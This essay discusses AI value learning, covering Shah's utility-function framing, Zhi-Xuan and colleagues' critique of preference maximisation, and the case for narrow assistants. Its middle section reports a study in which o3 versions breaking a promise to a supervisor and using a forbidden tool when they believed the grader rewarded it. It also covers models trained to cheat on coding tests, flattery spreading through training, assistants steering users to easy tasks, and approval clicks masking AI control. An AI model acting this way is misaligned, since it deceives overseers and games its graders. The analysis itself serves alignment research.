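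A better reply to the whole problem may be that the AI doesn't need to choose between the trainee's possible futures. If she concludes in 95 out of 100 simulated lives that patients should be free of pain, the AI can act on that and leave alone the questions on which her conclusions differ between lives. Another commenter mentioned Eric Drexler's suggestion that the world could improve enormously by the standards of every human value system, even though those systems conflict.

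This would be much safer, but it gives up part of Shah's original aim, which was to find a single function that leads to the best outcome when an AI maximises it perfectly. Shah argued that such a function exists as long as we can rank all possible courses of action, because we can then find a function that recommends the best one. A commenter objected that the ranking would be full of difficult judgement calls, and that we can't say what would make any of them mistaken. Shah accepted that the definition relied on normative judgements. The mathematics guarantees that some function fits the ranking, but it doesn't settle which year's view the trainee should believe.

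### Whether the AI adopts the goal it is given

In Shah's definition, the utility function is an explicit part of the AI, which maximises it. Developers of language models instead use a score to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and the model may learn to pursue something else that earned a high score in training. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

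A language model could learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The study therefore creates conditions under which the two would behave differently.

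The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership want another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. They didn't put these claims in the model's instructions, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

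They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Later versions favored the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, give figures for a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

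| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version that kept its promise 91 per cent of the time would look honest in an ordinary test. The same model with the opposite belief about the grader usually broke its promise, so its honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

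The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four tests its results wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It also measured more reward-seeking in two models that another laboratory had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

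The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their invented documents many times to get reliable results, so finding nothing in a new model wouldn't prove much. Still, the result is a serious problem for value learning. Even if the grader scored every action by a perfect aggregate of everyone's preferences, a reward-seeker would get the highest score, so training wouldn't correct it. The difference between it and a model that cared about those preferences would appear only when it thought nobody was grading.

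A newer experiment illustrates a more general way that training can produce traits nobody asked for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a very simple simulated policy with a reward that depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that doesn't affect the reward becomes more common if it tends to accompany high quality, and less common if it tends to accompany low quality. If no available action shows the trait, training has no effect on it.

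For example, suppose that half of a model's answers are good and that it flatters the user in 60 per cent of the good answers and 40 per cent of the bad ones. If training raises the share of good answers to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the share of answers that flatter the user rises from 50 to 58 per cent, although the grader never rewarded flattery.

Developers give models safety training before releasing them, which may help, but Højmark and colleagues worry that it could simply teach a reward-seeker what graders want in more situations. Another possible answer is to return to Shah's model and build an AI with an explicit utility function and a separate planner that maximises it. This would largely close the gap between the goal people specify and the goal the AI pursues. But developers would have to build AI very differently, and the planner would maximise the function as fully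 as it could, including any errors in it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The problems so far concern how an AI pursues people's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether it should maximise them at all. They attribute four assumptions to much work on alignment and reject each as a general rule.

The first is that *people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often can't rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. She may have no preference between them, and still have none after someone offers her £100 to stay. In that case she didn't value the two options equally, because the £100 would then have made her prefer staying. A single number for each option can't represent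 this. They suggest modelling such choices in three steps, in which people judge the options by several values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then decide.

The second is that *a rational agent maximises expected utility*. The usual argument is that anyone who doesn't can be exploited. Suppose the would-be emigrant has already accepted the £100. She is willing to swap staying with the £100 for moving, because she doesn't prefer either. She is then willing to swap moving for staying without the £100, for the same reason, which leaves her £100 worse off. But Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to rank every option.

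The third is that *an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences*. Besides the problem of changing values, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant maximizing its total reward over many tasks has an incentive to influence which tasks it gets. If it can get a reward of 10 on easy tasks and only 6 on hard ones, it gains by persuading its user to ask for easy ones. They suggest an AI that does its best at each task but has no preference about which tasks it gets, though they say it is unclear how to build one at scale.

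The fourth is that *an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences*. Here Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish what people would enjoy from what people think is right. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but many of them might also think it shouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that planning for everyone's preferences at once would be impossibly hard to compute. They also doubt that any company or government able to build such an AI would have an incentive to make it impartial, and warn that the AI would concentrate enormous power.

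Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant, for instance, would be unsure about what its user wants, help her think about a hard choice without making it for her, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. An AI that allocates beds would follow different standards. Where people haven't reached an agreement, an AI could follow the one they would have reached. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding version, in which developers would have to justify these standards to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

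Defenders of maximising preferences have some good replies. The copyright example may show only that the developers asked the wrong question. If they ask what the model should do, all things considered, the answers will include people's moral views, and can include their views about fair procedures too. An assistant can let the emigrant decide between options she can't rank, but the hospital's AI can't leave the decision open in this way because it has to give the bed to somebody.

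Another reply is that choosing standards also requires elicitation and aggregation. If many agreements are possible, people need a vote or a bargaining rule to choose one, and an AI that works out what they would have agreed to needs evidence about what they want. The nurse, the surgeon and the patient were already disagreeing about a standard when their preferences formed a cycle.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible, since everyone on the ward might accept that no patient should lose a bed for being rude without agreeing on the value of a year of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that maximising a learned reward can be appropriate for a limited task. Their criticism therefore weakens the idea of one function for everything much more than it weakens Martin's plan for a hospital.

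### The case for staying narrow

Many of these problems get worse as the AI's task gets broader, which is a reason to prefer narrow value learning. Shah told readers of *What is ambitious value learning?* that the ambitious version was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". Part of the difficulty, according to Shah's *What is narrow value learning?*, is that people in a truly new situation may not yet have developed criteria for judging what is good, which would leave the AI with nothing to infer. A narrow system doesn't have to generalise that far.

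In his essay for Arbital, Christiano suggests that narrow systems could help people answer the ambitious questions themselves. People could have an assistant that catches errors in their thinking, plenty of time, and a large group of advisers. They could then define a good outcome as one they would judge to be good after all this deliberation. Christiano also thinks that people who work with AI assistants may be able to carry out very sophisticated plans, in which case an AI that helps with short-term goals may be all they need.

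The narrow route handles changing values well because the assistant can keep asking. It also suits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want different standards for different roles. Small errors are less dangerous when the task is limited and someone checks the results, although the ward's nursing schedule was also a fairly narrow task. But staying narrow does little about reward-seeking. The models that broke their promises had a very narrow task, working on short pieces of code.

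An assistant must also understand some broad ideas very well. Christiano wants it to help people remain in control of their AI systems, so it has to learn what meaningful control is. If it treats any click on "approve" as control, it could make all the important decisions itself and just have people click to approve them.

Martin responded to the narrow route by arguing that people may well have to solve the ambitious problem eventually. Christiano partly agrees, because a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use them. Such plans will go far beyond correcting errors that people can easily recognise.

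How soon people need an ambitious solution therefore depends on how soon they let AI make decisions they can't check. A hospital can review last month's bed allocations and change the rule for allocating them. A fifty-year plan for the country's health would be much harder to review, especially if it changed what people wanted from a hospital.
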